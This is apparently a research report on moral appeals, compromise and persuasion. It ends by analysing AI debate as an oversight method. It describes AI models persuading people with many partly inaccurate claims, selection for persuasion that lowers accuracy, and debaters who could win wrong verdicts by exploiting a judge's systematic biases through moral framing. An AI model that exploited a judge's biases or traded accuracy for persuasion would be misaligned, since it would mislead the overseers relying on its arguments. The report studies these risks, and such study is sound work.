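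Assouline and Trager (2021), in *Concessions for Concession's Sake*, give some evidence against a purely tactical explanation. They asked a representative sample of Jewish Israelis about a peace settlement. All respondents saw the same terms, but the researchers described the settlement to some as a negotiating defeat for the Israeli side and to others as a defeat for the Palestinian side. The description strongly affected approval, but only among people whom the researchers had first made indignant by reminding them of Palestinian leaders celebrating attacks on civilians. These respondents wanted the other side to concede even without any material gain for themselves. They were answering a survey, so a tough answer could not win them better terms. Perceptions of fairness statistically accounted for much of the effect. In a smaller companion experiment, the description also affected approval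 among Palestinians.

The hotel negotiations also suggest that people weren't using values to get more for themselves. If they had been, they should have held on to their own favorite sites more often, but without the advice they did so about equally often in the two versions (3.39 and 3.30 times out of 8). A tactical negotiator would also have no reason to be less satisfied with an equally good deal.

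A negotiator can be sincere and still moralize tactically. If she believes the software is unjust, she may notice that saying so wins concessions, and start making the same claim about issues that matter less to her.

### Negotiators and judges

These experiments involved strangers, usually with little at stake. Larger payments might lead more people to trade, but real convictions are probably harder to give up than values that a researcher assigns for half an hour. Unlike the participants, council members meet repeatedly, so they can exchange votes on different issues over several months, but they may also remember who accused them of discrimination.

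Unlike all these participants, a judge in an AI debate has no side and nothing to trade. Because the judge only chooses between two answers, missing out on joint gains is not directly a problem for them, as it is for negotiators. The effects on perception seem more likely to carry over. Participants in the sustainability version were less likely to think that a deal could suit both companies, although one was possible in both versions. A judge who comes to see the hiring dispute as a clash of values might similarly underrate audited use, but might also see its advantages more easily because they have no company to represent.

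## Whether moral appeals persuade, from human and AI authors

A moral speech for the hiring ban could make residents who already oppose the software more determined without persuading undecided ones. A judge in an AI debate is supposed to be like the undecided residents, so whether moralizing helps a debater depends partly on whether moral appeals persuade people who don't already agree, and whether practical appeals would persuade them better.

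### What the reviews found

Two large meta-analyses, which pool the results of many earlier studies, appeared in 2026. *The Behavioral Impact of Moral Appeals* (2026), by Sylvia Xu and colleagues in *Personality and Social Psychology Bulletin*, covers messages that invoke moral obligations to change people's behavior, for example to raise vaccination rates. The University of Groningen's research summary, *Moral appeals have a behavioral impact* (2026), describes the average effect as positive but small. Appeals worked better when they stressed what is wrong with not complying, and when they added that most other people comply. Pushy language weakened them. Xu and colleagues found no condition in which moral appeals had a negative effect.

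Frohly, Galbiati and colleagues (2026), in *Forced to Face the Truth*, drew on more than 400 studies of moral reminders and found an average effect of 0.24 (Hedges' g, nearly the same as Cohen's d), but in 12 percent of the studies the reminders backfired significantly. The two meta-analyses can both be right, because a type of appeal may help on average and still backfire in particular studies. They also conflict less than they seem to about social norms, because Xu's example of a helpful norm describes what others do, whereas the norms that Frohly and colleagues found more likely to backfire say what people ought to do.

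Frohly and colleagues also found that reminders were especially effective when they gave information about consequences. Of the moral reminders, these most resemble a practical frame. For example, in either of the two speeches for the ban, a council member could mention how many qualified applicants the software rejects.

Both meta-analyses are mainly about getting people to do things widely considered good, rather than convincing them that a disputed policy is right. *Framing Morality*, a systematic review of 57 randomized experiments from 34 publications, is closer to the council's situation. It concludes that moral appeals can change attitudes, particularly when they fit the audience's ideology, but that it is unclear whether they are inherently more persuasive than other appeals. In some experiments, non-moral appeals did as well or better, especially when the issue had little moral relevance.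 Moral appeals sometimes backfired among people who knew little about the issue or whose ideology made them resistant.

In an AI debate about a practical question, the question is likely to have little moral relevance, and the judge is likely to know little about it, since judges usually know less than the debaters. If these results carry over to such debates, a moral appeal would start at a disadvantage.

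The evidence for fitting moral appeals to an audience's ideology may be weaker than it once looked. In an influential 2016 experiment, Wolsko and colleagues found that American conservatives became more favorable to environmental protection after reading a message about patriotism, authority and the purity of nature. *The limits of moral framing in promoting pro-environmentalism* (Voit, Twardawski and Fischer, 2026) repeated the study with a preregistered plan, and its title suggests that the technique achieves less than the original experiment implied.

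Experiments of this kind also tend to use a single text for each set of values. If the patriotic message does better, the reason could be its patriotism or just better writing. To avoid this problem, the psychologist Andrew Luttrell and his colleague Jacob Teeny have planned a study of morally reframed environmental arguments that samples many messages. *Nature Human Behaviour* accepted the plan in principle.

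### Moral arguments work better on moral attitudes

Attitudes that people see as moral tend to survive direct challenges, as Luttrell and Togans point out. But those challenges may have used the wrong kind of argument. Luttrell, Philipp-Muller and Petty (2019), in *Challenging Moral Attitudes With Moral Messages*, tested this with hundreds of Americans who favored legalizing marijuana, some for moral reasons and some not. Half, chosen at random, read an essay called "Legalizing Marijuana: Harmful and Immoral", which argued that legalization would unfairly harm marginalized groups and create exploitative industries. The other half read "Legalizing Marijuana: Unwise and Impractical", which argued that it would be costly and hard to regulate. On average, the two sets of arguments were equally compelling.

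Among people who read the practical essay, those who saw legalization as more of a moral issue changed their opinions less. This pattern did not appear among people who read the moral essay. That essay was more persuasive than the practical one for people who held their opinion for moral reasons, but no more persuasive, and sometimes less, for everyone else. A study about recycling produced the same result, which psychologists call a matching effect.

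Luttrell explains the effect in an article for the Society for Personality and Social Psychology. People who support legalization because they think it is right want to base their opinion on what is right. An essay about the cost of regulation does not challenge that belief, so they have little reason to reconsider.

An argument can also match the particular values a person holds. *Susceptibility to Moral Arguments Among Liberals and Conservatives* proposes that arguments work when they "feel right" because they fit what the listener already believes. Moral reframing relies on this kind of fit. An argument can match a person's values without matching the basis of her opinion on the issue. For example, a councillor may care deeply about loyalty and still think of hiring software as an ordinary purchase. Telling her that the software turns away veterans would match her values but not the practical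 basis of her opinion about the software.

In the city's dispute, the matching effect suggests that the practical speech would work better on colleagues who support the software because it saves money. The moral speech should work better on a colleague who supports it because she thinks it treats applicants more fairly than human interviewers do. A debate judge who sees the question as practical is more like the colleagues who care about saving money.

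A moral speech may also strengthen the opinions of people who already agree with it. In The Jury Expert, a magazine about trials, Luttrell describes experiments on whether an attitude becomes stronger when people merely see it as linked to morality, even if it does not come from their core moral beliefs. He, Petty, Briñol and Wagner concluded in their 2016 research article that calling an attitude moral is enough to strengthen it.

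If so, moralizing an issue could make people harder to persuade with practical arguments later. The marijuana experiment doesn't establish this, because Luttrell and colleagues measured how much people already based their attitudes on morality and did not change it. People who moralize an issue may differ from others in ways that also affect how they respond to arguments.

### Early research on moral language in machine-written arguments

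Researchers were building systems to write moral arguments before chatbots became widespread. *The Moral Debater* (Alshomary, El Baff and colleagues, 2022) extended Project Debater, an IBM system that assembles arguments from 400 million news articles. A user chooses a topic, a side and a set of moral values. The software retrieves sentences about the topic and keeps those that a classifier labels as expressing those values. It then selects claims and evidence for the chosen side and arranges them into an argument.

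Three liberals and three conservatives ranked arguments for and against ten positions. Each time, they compared one argument that stressed care and fairness, one that stressed loyalty, authority and purity, and one for which the researchers specified no values. Both groups preferred the care and fairness arguments, which had an average rank of 1.72 (1 is best), compared with 2.08 for the arguments without specified values and 2.20 for those about loyalty, authority and purity. A possible reason, from *Cognitive ability and ideology join forces in the culture war*, is that nearly everyone values arguments about harm and fairness, while many people hardly value the other kinds at all.

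However, the system had trouble producing the arguments meant to appeal to conservatives. Two of the researchers marked the moral content of the texts. Loyalty, authority and purity made up 66 percent of that content in the arguments meant to stress those values, and 68 percent in the arguments without chosen values. The study therefore provides little evidence about whether such values persuade conservatives. It had six participants, who ranked how effective the arguments seemed and did not report whether they had changed their minds, so it mainly shows that software could aim an argument at a moral value.

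Later models used a lot of moral language even when nobody asked for it. *Large Language Models are as persuasive as humans, but how?* (Carrasco-Farré, 2024) analyzed arguments about 56 claims, such as that shops should be allowed to sell lab-grown meat. People wrote some of the arguments, and Claude 3 Opus, an Anthropic model from 2024, wrote the rest. A dictionary-based count of moral language averaged 12.09 for the model's arguments and 9.91 for the human ones. The model scored higher under all four prompts, including when it was prompted to use logical reasoning.

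An earlier Anthropic experiment found these human and AI arguments equally persuasive, so the model's extra moral language gave it no overall advantage. That language could still have made up for a weakness, such as the model's more complicated sentences. Counting words is a rough measure of moral language, because words like "safely" and "protect" are also common in practical arguments. The data seem to include each of the model's 224 arguments three times, once for each reader, which would make the differences look more certain than they are.

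### Eight ways to make a model persuasive

*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025), a much larger project, directly compared moral reframing with other strategies. It reports three experiments with 76,977 British adults, 19 language models and 707 political issues. Participants rated their agreement with a political statement from 0 to 100, discussed it with a model instructed to persuade them, and then rated it again. The conversations averaged seven turns and nine minutes. The researchers randomly gave the model one of eight prompts.

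| Prompt | What it told the model to do |
|---|---|
| Information | Present a lot of facts and evidence |
| Moral reframing | Connect the position to the listener's core moral values |
| Deep canvassing | Draw out the listener's views before making arguments |
| Storytelling | Share personal experiences and build a compelling narrative |
| Norms | Show that other people, especially similar or important ones, agree |
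| Debate | Combine rhetorical techniques from debates in the UK Parliament |
| Mega | Use any or none of the strategies above |
| Basic | Be as persuasive as possible, with no strategy suggested |

The information prompt was the most persuasive, beating the basic prompt by 2.29 percentage points (95 percent confidence interval 1.84 to 2.75), compared with 1.37 points for the second-best prompt. Relative to a control group, the information prompt moved opinions by 10.60 points and the basic prompt by 8.34. Moral reframing and deep canvassing were both significantly less persuasive than the basic prompt.

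The more persuasive prompts seem to have worked by getting models to make more factual claims. The number of checkable claims a prompt produced correlated at 0.76 with its persuasiveness, but the estimate is very uncertain (0.05 to 0.99) because there were only eight prompts. Each additional claim was associated with a gain of about 0.3 points in persuasion. One version of GPT-4o made more than 25 claims per conversation under the information prompt and fewer than 10 under the others, but 62 percent of its claims were rated accurate under the information prompt, compared with 78 percent under the others.

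This may be why moral reframing did poorly. A model that uses its turns to connect hiring software to the listener's sense of loyalty has less room for error rates, prices and audit results.

When researchers told models to appeal to moral values, the models were less persuasive than when they received no advice. This counts against the fear that moral appeals are the most persuasive thing an AI can say, and that any system trained to win arguments will therefore end up moralizing.

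Hackenburg and colleagues also selected replies for persuasion directly. They trained a second model to predict which reply would change a participant's mind most, then used it to choose among at least 12 candidates at each turn. This made open-source models 2.32 points more persuasive, but they also made about one more claim per conversation, and the share of accurate claims fell by 2.22 percentage points. Training a debater on verdicts would create a similar pressure. The published analysis does not measure whether selection also increased moral language.

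### Why a poor result for reframing is not a poor result for moralizing

A model that follows the reframing prompt might tell a patriotic listener that the hiring software rejects veterans, without adding that the city is complicit in an injustice or that using the software with audits would still be wrong. None of the eight prompts specifically asked for arguments like those last two.

The experiments did not compare moral frames with practical frames, either. The basic prompt left models free to moralize, and Carrasco-Farré's results suggest that some do so by default. The information prompt did not rule out moral arguments, since facts often support them. For example, the claim that the software rejects qualified applicants from one group twice as often as those from another is a checkable claim about its performance, and if true, it is also strong evidence that the software discriminates.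 The most persuasive conversations may have included moral arguments supported by many facts.

The experiments also measured agreement with a policy, not willingness to compromise. Kodapanakkal and colleagues found that messages that are about equally persuasive can have opposite effects on moral conviction, so a strategy that changes fewer opinions could still make people less willing to compromise than one that changes more. To test this with AI, researchers could ask participants about their moral conviction after each conversation and then ask them to rate a specific compromise.

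### AI systems against champion debaters

AI systems have since become more persuasive than expert humans, at least in text conversations. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, report four experiments with 18,978 conversations. In one experiment, AI moved opinions 4.6 points more than 56 elite debaters did. The debaters, who included four world champions, had helped choose the issues, spent about eight paid hours on research and competed for prizes of up to £1,000.

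Claude Opus 4.6 also persuaded people to give more money than professional fundraisers did. After talking to one or the other, participants could donate any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Compared with a conversation about something else, the model raised the average donation by about 21 pence and the fundraisers by about 7.

Information again seems to explain much of the difference. The AI systems made about 37 checkable claims per conversation. When the researchers limited them to a human debater's speed and message length, they made only about 12 and were no more persuasive than human debaters who had received coaching and practiced against the AI. The total number of claims predicted persuasion better than the number of accurate claims. Participants were also bad at noticing falsehoods, since the share of inaccurate claims was almost unrelated to whether they thought their partner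 had made things up.

Appealing to values did not make the human persuaders more persuasive. In 71 percent of their conversations, they said they had relied more on stories, their partner's values, or open questions and listening than on facts, and these conversations were no more persuasive than those that relied mainly on facts. This evidence is weaker than the 2025 comparison of prompts because the persuaders chose their own approach and the result groups values with stories and listening, but it points in the same direction.

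Most of the persuasion had worn off five to ten months later. The effect of the AI conversations on opinions had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the effect of the human conversations was no longer detectable. This fading is reassuring about public opinion but less so about AI debate, where the judge gives a verdict right after reading the arguments. The participants were also all people, and an AI judge might respond differently.

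### Models with a moral outlook

A model can also change how people think about right and wrong without arguing for any policy. In *Morally Programmed LLMs Reshape Human Morality*, Lyu, Kim and colleagues (2026) built two versions of GPT-4o, one that reasoned from moral rules and one that reasoned from overall consequences. In the first experiment, 124 people judged 20 moral dilemmas alone. A week later, they discussed each dilemma with one of the models and then judged it again. Two weeks after that, they judged all 20 again alone.

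In half of the dilemmas, a harmful act would do more good than harm. In the other half, a similar act would not be worth it, so people with either outlook would reject it. Someone who rejects the act every time seems to be following a rule, while someone who accepts it only when the benefits are large enough seems to be weighing consequences. The researchers used each person's pattern of answers to score the two tendencies separately.

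Each model raised the score that matched its own outlook and left the other score about the same. Right after the discussions, people who had talked to the rule-based model scored higher on rule-following than the other group (d = 0.90) and lower on weighing consequences (d = 0.98). Two weeks later, the differences were still 0.53 and 0.73. These are large effects, but each participant had about 49 exchanges with the model, far more than in the political conversations. The last test also reused the dilemmas they had discussed, so some participants may have remembered their answers.

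In the second experiment, 274 Americans either discussed the dilemmas with one of the models or judged them alone. They then gave their opinions on 11 proposed policies, including mandatory vaccination, restrictions on gun ownership and the death penalty. The rule-based model increased rule-following, which predicted less support for the policies. This indirect effect was significant for people's voting intentions on all 11 policies and for their agreement with 10 of them. The model that weighed consequences had no significant indirect effect on any policy.

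Lyu and colleagues explain the difference by noting that people who weigh consequences can still disagree about what the consequences will be. People who worry about breaking a moral rule may prefer to leave things as they are to avoid feeling responsible for a wrong. The evidence is weaker for policies than for dilemmas. The researchers randomly assigned people to a model, but the link between rule-following and policy opinions is only a correlation.

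This research comes closer to moralizing than the reframing prompt did, because Ryan suspects that people refuse compromises when they treat an attitude as a rule. But a general tendency to follow rules differs from moral conviction about a particular issue, and Lyu and colleagues did not offer anyone a compromise. The rule-based model also seems to have favored the status quo rather than a political side. A resident who had talked to it might therefore oppose buying the hiring software if the city had not yet done so, but oppose a ban if the software were already in use, since the ban would then be the new policy.

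## When a moral objection is a good reason to refuse a compromise

Surveys and experiments can show that people with moral convictions refuse more compromises, but not whether they are right to refuse, which depends on the deal. Someone who rejected a settlement that kept other people enslaved would count as uncompromising in Ryan's studies, and so would someone who rejected a sensible change to pension rules. Philosophers have tried to explain how these refusals differ, with some more worried about bad settlements and others about unjustified refusals.

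### Settlements that are wrong whatever they buy

The philosopher Avishai Margalit (2006), in *I. Indecent Compromise II. Decent Peace*, defends compromise in general and even argues that peace can sometimes take priority over justice. He makes an exception for what he calls a rotten compromise, an agreement that establishes or maintains a political order based on systematic cruelty and humiliation. By humiliation he means treating people as if they were not human. The victims usually have no part in making the agreement.

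Margalit starts from the premise that morality governs how we treat others simply because they are human, so it depends on the idea of a shared humanity. A political order that systematically treats some people as less than human attacks that idea, and with it the basis for calling anything wrong. Greater wealth or convenience for the parties therefore cannot make up for such an order.

One of his examples is the Munich agreement of 1938, in which Britain and France let Hitler take the Sudetenland, a largely German-speaking part of Czechoslovakia. Margalit doesn't doubt that the British prime minister, Neville Chamberlain, sincerely wanted peace, but he thinks the agreement was rotten because Chamberlain made it with Hitler, who rejected the idea of a shared humanity. The terms alone didn't make it rotten. If a democratic German government had asked for the region in the name of self-determination,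 its case might have been flawed, but it would still have been a moral one.

The moral objection to the US Constitution was to its terms, which protected the import of slaves until 1808 and required states to hand over people who had escaped slavery. The abolitionist William Lloyd Garrison called the arrangement "a covenant with death." Margalit is slower to condemn it, because he thinks the union probably did more to undermine slavery than to maintain it. For him, the moral question is what the framers could have expected in good faith at the time. He thinks that expecting the union to end slavery would justify the compromise only if they expected this within a generation, because nobody may sacrifice the lives of living people for the benefit of later generations.

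James Madison, one of the framers, defended the 1808 clause by pointing out that the old arrangement allowed slave imports forever. But Margalit considers a deal that leaves people in slavery for a generation unacceptable, even if it improves on the existing situation, unless it is the only way to prevent much worse cruelty and humiliation.

That exception makes the rule harder to apply. Margalit admits in the lectures that it is an overstatement to say people must avoid rotten compromises "come what may". But once they may accept one to prevent something worse, they have to compare cruelties, and each side can claim to be preventing the greater one. A reviewer in Commonweal found similar ambiguities in his later book, which treats a deal with Stalin as more acceptable than one with Hitler because Stalin's regime, though cruel, did not completely exclude anyone from moral consideration. Philosophy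 Now's *Margalit and Limits to Political Compromise* describes a stricter position, in which a single humiliating clause, like a cockroach in a bowl of soup, ruins the whole agreement.

On any of these readings, the prohibition covers very few agreements. Biased hiring is a serious wrong, but it is not normally part of a political order based on cruelty and humiliation. So a council member who wants to reject audited use of the hiring software needs a more specific argument about the harm it would do and the alternatives.

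### What moral conviction contributes

Unjust arrangements often last until enough people refuse to live with them, and moral conviction can give people a reason to act. In an example from Kovacheff and colleagues, a person might consider it objectively true both that 13 is a prime number and that American drone strikes are immoral, but only the second belief gives them a reason to persuade friends, vote or protest. Skitka and colleagues also link moral conviction to voting and activism. Moral conviction can lead people to reject a court ruling or a majority opinion, and the same independence can help them resist an unjust government.

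But people with strong convictions may also resist a just authority. Kovacheff and colleagues describe research in which people who were sure of a defendant's guilt before the trial saw punishment as morally required and cared less about due process. In extreme cases, moral conviction can motivate violence. The civic value of a moral conviction therefore depends heavily on whether it is correct, which the standard survey questions do not measure.

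### When standing on principle goes wrong

In *Valuing Compromise for the Common Good*, the political theorists Gutmann and Thompson (2013) describe an uncompromising mindset, in which people stand on principle and mistrust their opponents. They think it is useful in election campaigns, which only one side can win, and in protest movements, which need to mobilize supporters, but harmful when politicians keep it while governing. So a council member who once led protests against the hiring software might have been right to reject any deal then, but might have good reason to consider one now that she votes on the contract.

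They argue that people in a democracy disagree so deeply that they can rarely change anything without making concessions. A general refusal to compromise therefore favors the status quo, even when every side wants reform. They advise politicians to ask whether a proposal improves on the status quo, which includes what will happen if nobody acts.

Gutmann and Thompson also reject the common advice to compromise on interests but never on principles, because people rarely achieve more than part of what their principles demand. The US tax reform of 1986 closed loopholes that favored the wealthy, as liberals wanted, and cut the top tax rates, as conservatives wanted, so each side accepted a measure that went against its principles.

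Gutmann and Thompson acknowledge that someone may reasonably reject an improvement if accepting it would prevent a better reform later. A more serious problem is that a deal can benefit everyone negotiating it while harming people who are not there, as the Constitution's slavery clauses did. They define the common good as benefiting all members of society, which partly answers this problem, but the definition helps only if the negotiators count everyone.

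Other philosophers see excessive moral judgment as a fault in its own right, which they call moralism. *Too Much of a Good Thing* (Vaccarezza and Zuolo, 2025) compares several accounts of it. Julia Driver defines moralism as an illicit use of moral considerations and describes three forms: treating acts that go beyond duty as obligatory, allowing no exceptions to a rule, and treating nonmoral matters as moral.

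In *Messy Morality* (2008), which Nadeau (2009) reviewed, C. A. J. Coady describes six forms of moralism. One is seeing moral issues where there are none or exaggerating those that exist, as when people who morally oppose condoms come to doubt that condoms work against HIV. Another is focusing on one moral concern and neglecting others, as when supporters of human rights call for a military intervention that would endanger civilians. The other four are imposing one society's values on another, reducing a complicated situation to abstract principles, condemning a whole society for what its leaders did, and expecting too much from moral appeals.

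These accounts share the premise that moral considerations have a proper place and weight, so even a person with good values can misapply them. But nobody can identify a misuse without first deciding what morality requires. A defender of slavery could have called Garrison a moralist. Vaccarezza and Zuolo accept that people's everyday use of the word depends largely on their own moral commitments. They also pair each form of moralism with an opposite failing, such as being too ready to accept excuses. A critic who calls the speech against the hiring software moralistic therefore still has to explain what is wrong with it.

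In *Moralization and Mismoralization in Public Health*, Kraaijeveld and Jamrozik (2022) use the term mismoralization for moralizing an issue without justification. To identify it, they check whether the moral concepts and arguments are valid, and whether people are missing relevant facts, relying on irrelevant ones or misunderstanding what causes what.

Their historical example is tuberculosis. In the 1880s, as people learned that it was contagious, they gained a legitimate moral reason to avoid infecting others. But health campaigners went further, holding women responsible for keeping the disease out of the home and blaming poor people for catching it, although poverty forced many of them to live where infection was likely.

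Kraaijeveld and Jamrozik similarly argue that people who caught Covid generally don't deserve blame. Blame requires that a person could both understand the risk and control it, and hardly anyone can avoid an endemic virus for life. They also argue that people were wrong to moralize vaccination, because the vaccines available in 2022 did not fully prevent infection or transmission. They cite an estimate that, in most settings, vaccine passports would have to exclude at least 1,000 unvaccinated people to prevent one transmission.

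The argument about vaccination is weaker. Kraaijeveld and Jamrozik concede that vaccination may make people somewhat less likely to infect others and may save scarce hospital care, but consider these effects too small to justify strong moral condemnation. How much risk people may impose on others is a moral question, so someone could accept all their facts and still disagree. Kraaijeveld and Jamrozik also acknowledge that moralizing a health problem can bring it more government attention and research funding.

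Moral grandstanding is a fault in the speaker's motives. *Moralising to Impress* (Tosi and Warmke 2020) defines it as the use of moral talk for self-promotion. One form they describe in their book *Grandstanding* is "trumping up," or making a moral issue out of something that was not one before. Another is exaggerating a moral claim to seem more sensitive than everyone else. They assume that moral talk should do some good, and that people misuse it when their main aim is to look good. *Moral grandstanding as a threat to free expression* (2020) adds that grandstanding discourages people from challenging popular views and makes it harder for them to change their minds.

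Not everyone agrees that this kind of talk is harmful. Levy and Westra think it can support public moral discussion, according to *What's wrong with virtue signaling?*, which argues against them. Motives are also hard to detect, and a vain speaker may be right. For example, a council member who wants applause for opposing the hiring software may still have the error rates right. In *Moral grandstanding*, Tosi and Warmke (2017) warn against using the charge of grandstanding to attack people whose views we dislike. *Moral grandstanding and the norms of moral discourse* recommends responding to what people claim instead of guessing why they claim it.

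### Five questions about a moral objection

These arguments suggest five questions that can help separate a sound moral objection from one that only blocks a trade.

1. Does the moral claim name a specific wrong and its victims? Garrison could say who was enslaved and what the law allowed others to do to them. A council member who only says that the software "betrays our values" gives her colleagues nothing to check or fix.

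2. Does it apply equally to the speaker's own proposal? Under a ban, city staff would screen the applications, and they may discriminate too. If both options involve the same wrong, the council has to ask which involves less of it.

3. Does it survive when someone states the facts without loaded words? Instead of "complicit in discrimination," the speaker could say how many qualified people the software rejects, from which groups, and what the city knows about it. (A debate judge could similarly check whether a change of wording changes the verdict.) The plain version must still say who does what to whom, because bland language can hide a wrong. Madison, for example, kept the word "slave" out of the Constitution.

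4. Does it rule out the middle option or only count against it? To rule the option out, the speaker must explain why neither safeguards nor benefits could make it acceptable. Margalit gives such an explanation for slavery. With many other wrongs, reducing the harm is worthwhile, and whatever remains is a reason to prefer a better option if there is one.

5. Is the charge against the opponent's character relevant to the decision? Vaccarezza and Zuolo use the word judgmentalism for moving improperly from criticism of an act to condemnation of the person. Character does matter if the council has to rely on someone's word or put that person in charge of the audits.

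An objection can fail the last question and still be sound, since a speaker may insult her opponents and be right about the policy. Failing the question about her own proposal is more serious, because the wrong she describes may then be a reason to choose the option she opposes.

### The same objection in two cities

Suppose two cities are considering software to help with hiring. It would score recorded interviews in City A and written applications in City B. Each city runs a trial in which experienced interviewers first identify the qualified applicants. The table shows how many of every 100 qualified applicants each option would turn away. The numbers are invented.

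| Option | City A: people who stutter | City A: everyone else | City B: minority applicants | City B: everyone else |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Ban, with staff screening everyone | 22 | 20 | 30 | 20 |
| Software without audits | 60 | 20 | 28 | 20 |
| Software with audits and staff review | 55 | 20 | 16 | 14 |

In City A, the software lowers people's scores when they pause. The audits reveal the problem, but the vendor cannot fix it, and the staff who review rejections see only the scores. A council member objects that the city would deny people interviews because they stutter, although the jobs do not require fluent speech.

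She has named the wrong and its victims. The ban she proposes involves much less of the same wrong, with a gap of 2 between the groups instead of 35. She can also make her objection without the word "discrimination" by saying that audited use would turn away 33 more of every 100 qualified applicants who stutter than staff screening would.

This is a good reason to reject audited use as proposed, because the safeguards barely work, the ban avoids nearly all the harm, and the people who lose interviews get little or nothing in return. The objection doesn't rule out every middle option, since the software could still check for missing documents. It also doesn't show that the supporters are heartless. But if one of them had hidden the trial results, the council would have reason to doubt her other figures.

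In City B, a council member gives the moral speech from the start of this report. She too names a wrong and its victims, and she is right that the software turns away qualified minority applicants more often than others. But under the ban she proposes, 30 of every 100 qualified minority applicants would be turned away, compared with 16 under audited use, and the gap between the groups would widen from 2 to 10 per 100.

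Her objection is that, even with audits, the software would reject minority applicants at a rate two percentage points higher than other applicants. That is a reason to keep improving the software, but not to replace it with something that produces a larger gap. Her charge of complicity also fails, because a council that voted for the ban after reading the trial results would knowingly choose the larger gap.

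She could instead argue that a machine should never reject a person, whatever the error rates. Having staff review every rejection might satisfy that objection if the reviewers really make the decision.

### Where reasonable people will still differ

The questions do not determine how much weight a wrong should carry. In City A, audited use is not rotten in Margalit's sense, so someone who judges by consequences might accept it if the savings could pay for something vital, such as a clinic. Someone who thinks the city may never knowingly disadvantage people because of a disability would still refuse. In City B, someone with a similar rule about minority applicants might reject both the ban and audited use and ask for another way of screening.

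People can also disagree about how long a temporary wrong may last. If City A's vendor promised to fix the software within two years, some council members would compare the whole contract with the alternatives, as Madison did with the Constitution. Others would say that a better system later does not justify the harm to applicants rejected in the meantime.

A more basic disagreement is whether any policy question is merely practical. For anyone who judges right and wrong by consequences, the cost of the software is a moral matter because the city could spend the money on people who need it, and so is the error rate because errors affect people's lives.

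The label "practical" can be partisan when it makes one side's values look like common sense and the other side's like an intrusion. The practical speech for the ban covered lost candidates, lawsuits and staff time, which are all burdens on the city, but left out how a rejection harms the applicant. People who benefit from an arrangement may also find it easier to call it a practical matter than people who suffer under it.

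Other philosophers want to limit how far morality reaches. According to Vaccarezza and Zuolo, Craig Taylor argues that impartial moral theories distort our understanding of the many kinds of value in a human life. Margalit thinks politics follows two conflicting pictures, an economic one in which people can exchange anything and a religious one in which some things are not for sale. He thinks it is a mistake to ignore either.

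Someone who considers every policy question moral can still use the five questions, because a moral reason does not have to be a prohibition. She could think that audited use is the morally better option in City B. But she would be right to ask supporters of the software whose losses they have left out of their calculations.

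## How moralizing could change the verdict in an AI debate

The two councils could check a moral objection against trial results, but a judge in an AI debate may have only what the debaters choose to say, and usually knows less about the subject than they do. The designers of AI debate still expected it to work because they thought the truth would have an advantage. That advantage is weaker when the debaters disagree about what should count, and moralizing can turn a practical question into that kind of disagreement.

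### Why lies should be hard to defend

Irving and colleagues illustrate the advantage with a game in which two debaters can see a photograph but the judge cannot. Each debater may show the judge one pixel. Suppose the photograph shows a cat, and the honest debater says the center of a small rectangle is the cat's green eye. Her opponent, who claims the animal is a dog, has to explain the green, so he says it is a blade of grass. She replies that grass would also show green at the top or bottom of the rectangle. Each lie commits him to more claims about the picture, and she can attack whichever is easiest to disprove. Eventually they disagree about a single pixel, and she reveals it. Irving and colleagues played the game informally and found it extremely difficult to lie.

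The judge only has to check the last step of the debate. Let H be the judge's decision procedure, which returns 1 if the first debater wins. In a debate of two statements on a question q, she wins if she can make a statement x such that H(q, x, y) = 1 for every possible reply y. In theory, with more statements, perfect debaters can settle much harder questions, such as who wins a game of Go with a limited number of turns, while the judge still does only quick calculations.

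However, this result takes H as given, including the judge's reactions to wording. If a judge always chooses the ban after hearing the word "complicit", perfect debaters will use the word. The mathematics guarantees an answer that the judge cannot be argued out of, but that answer is right only if the judge responds to the right things. Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2026) make the same point about people in *Confirmation Bias*. They write that for debate to succeed, truthful arguments should have a systematic advantage in persuading the judge, and that human biases make this uncertain.

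### When the debaters disagree about what should count

Irving and colleagues also describe a debate about where to go on vacation. One debater suggests Alaska and the other suggests Bali, which sounds warmer. The first points out that the judge's passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and the second answers that expedited service takes only two weeks. Each fact matters because the judge already knows what she wants from a vacation. Suppose the first debater had instead said that it is wrong to fly so far for pleasure because of the emissions. Both sides might agree on the emissions but disagree about how much they should count against a warm beach, and no further fact about passports or flights would settle that disagreement.

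The moral speech for the hiring ban has the same structure. Its factual claims may all be true, in which case an opponent has no lie to expose. But its conclusion depends on the premise that no saving could justify using such software, and the judge can't check that premise the way they could check a pixel.

Honest debaters keep some of their advantage, since moral arguments usually include factual claims. If a debater says the ban would treat applicants more fairly, an honest opponent can show that staff screening discriminates more. The better moral argument may also be easier to defend, as someone who believes in moral truths could argue, but the photograph game doesn't support this, because the liar lost to a fact the judge could see.

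The debate format may help a debater who moralizes. Irving and colleagues want a debater to be able to win by exposing a flaw in one of the opponent's arguments, even if the opponent made several. This rule suits a mathematical proof, where one false step invalidates the whole, but a policy can have a serious drawback and still be the best one available. A judge who applies the rule too broadly could treat a single moral drawback as a refutation of audited use.

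A debate also follows one line of argument, whereas a policy decision usually combines several considerations. Irving and colleagues suggest that one debater could summarize how the considerations add up and let the other challenge any part of the summary. They think this works perfectly when the considerations combine by simple addition, but are unsure whether it works in general. In the hiring dispute, the debaters disagree about how much weight discrimination has relative to money, and the total depends on that weight.

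### Errors that judges share

Judges make some mistakes at random, for example because they are tired or misread a number. These mistakes favor each side about equally often, so averaging over many verdicts removes most of their effect. Systematic errors favor the same kind of argument every time, so averaging doesn't remove their effect.

*Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) is concerned with tasks that have no clear evaluation criteria and on which human judgment is systematically flawed. Weighing a moral objection against a cost lacks clear criteria. It is harder to say whether people's judgment about it is systematically flawed, but a verdict that depended on how the objection was worded would be a sign that it is.

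Even a rare systematic error can produce many wrong verdicts, because debaters choose what to argue about. Suppose a judge goes wrong on only 2 percent of the questions people normally ask, all of them ones where one side can plausibly allege a moral wrong. If trained debaters turn 40 percent of their debates into questions of that kind, the judge will be wrong 40 percent of the time. More research by the judge may not help. In an experiment by Recchia and colleagues, people who checked an AI system's answers online became more confident in them, even when the answers were wrong.

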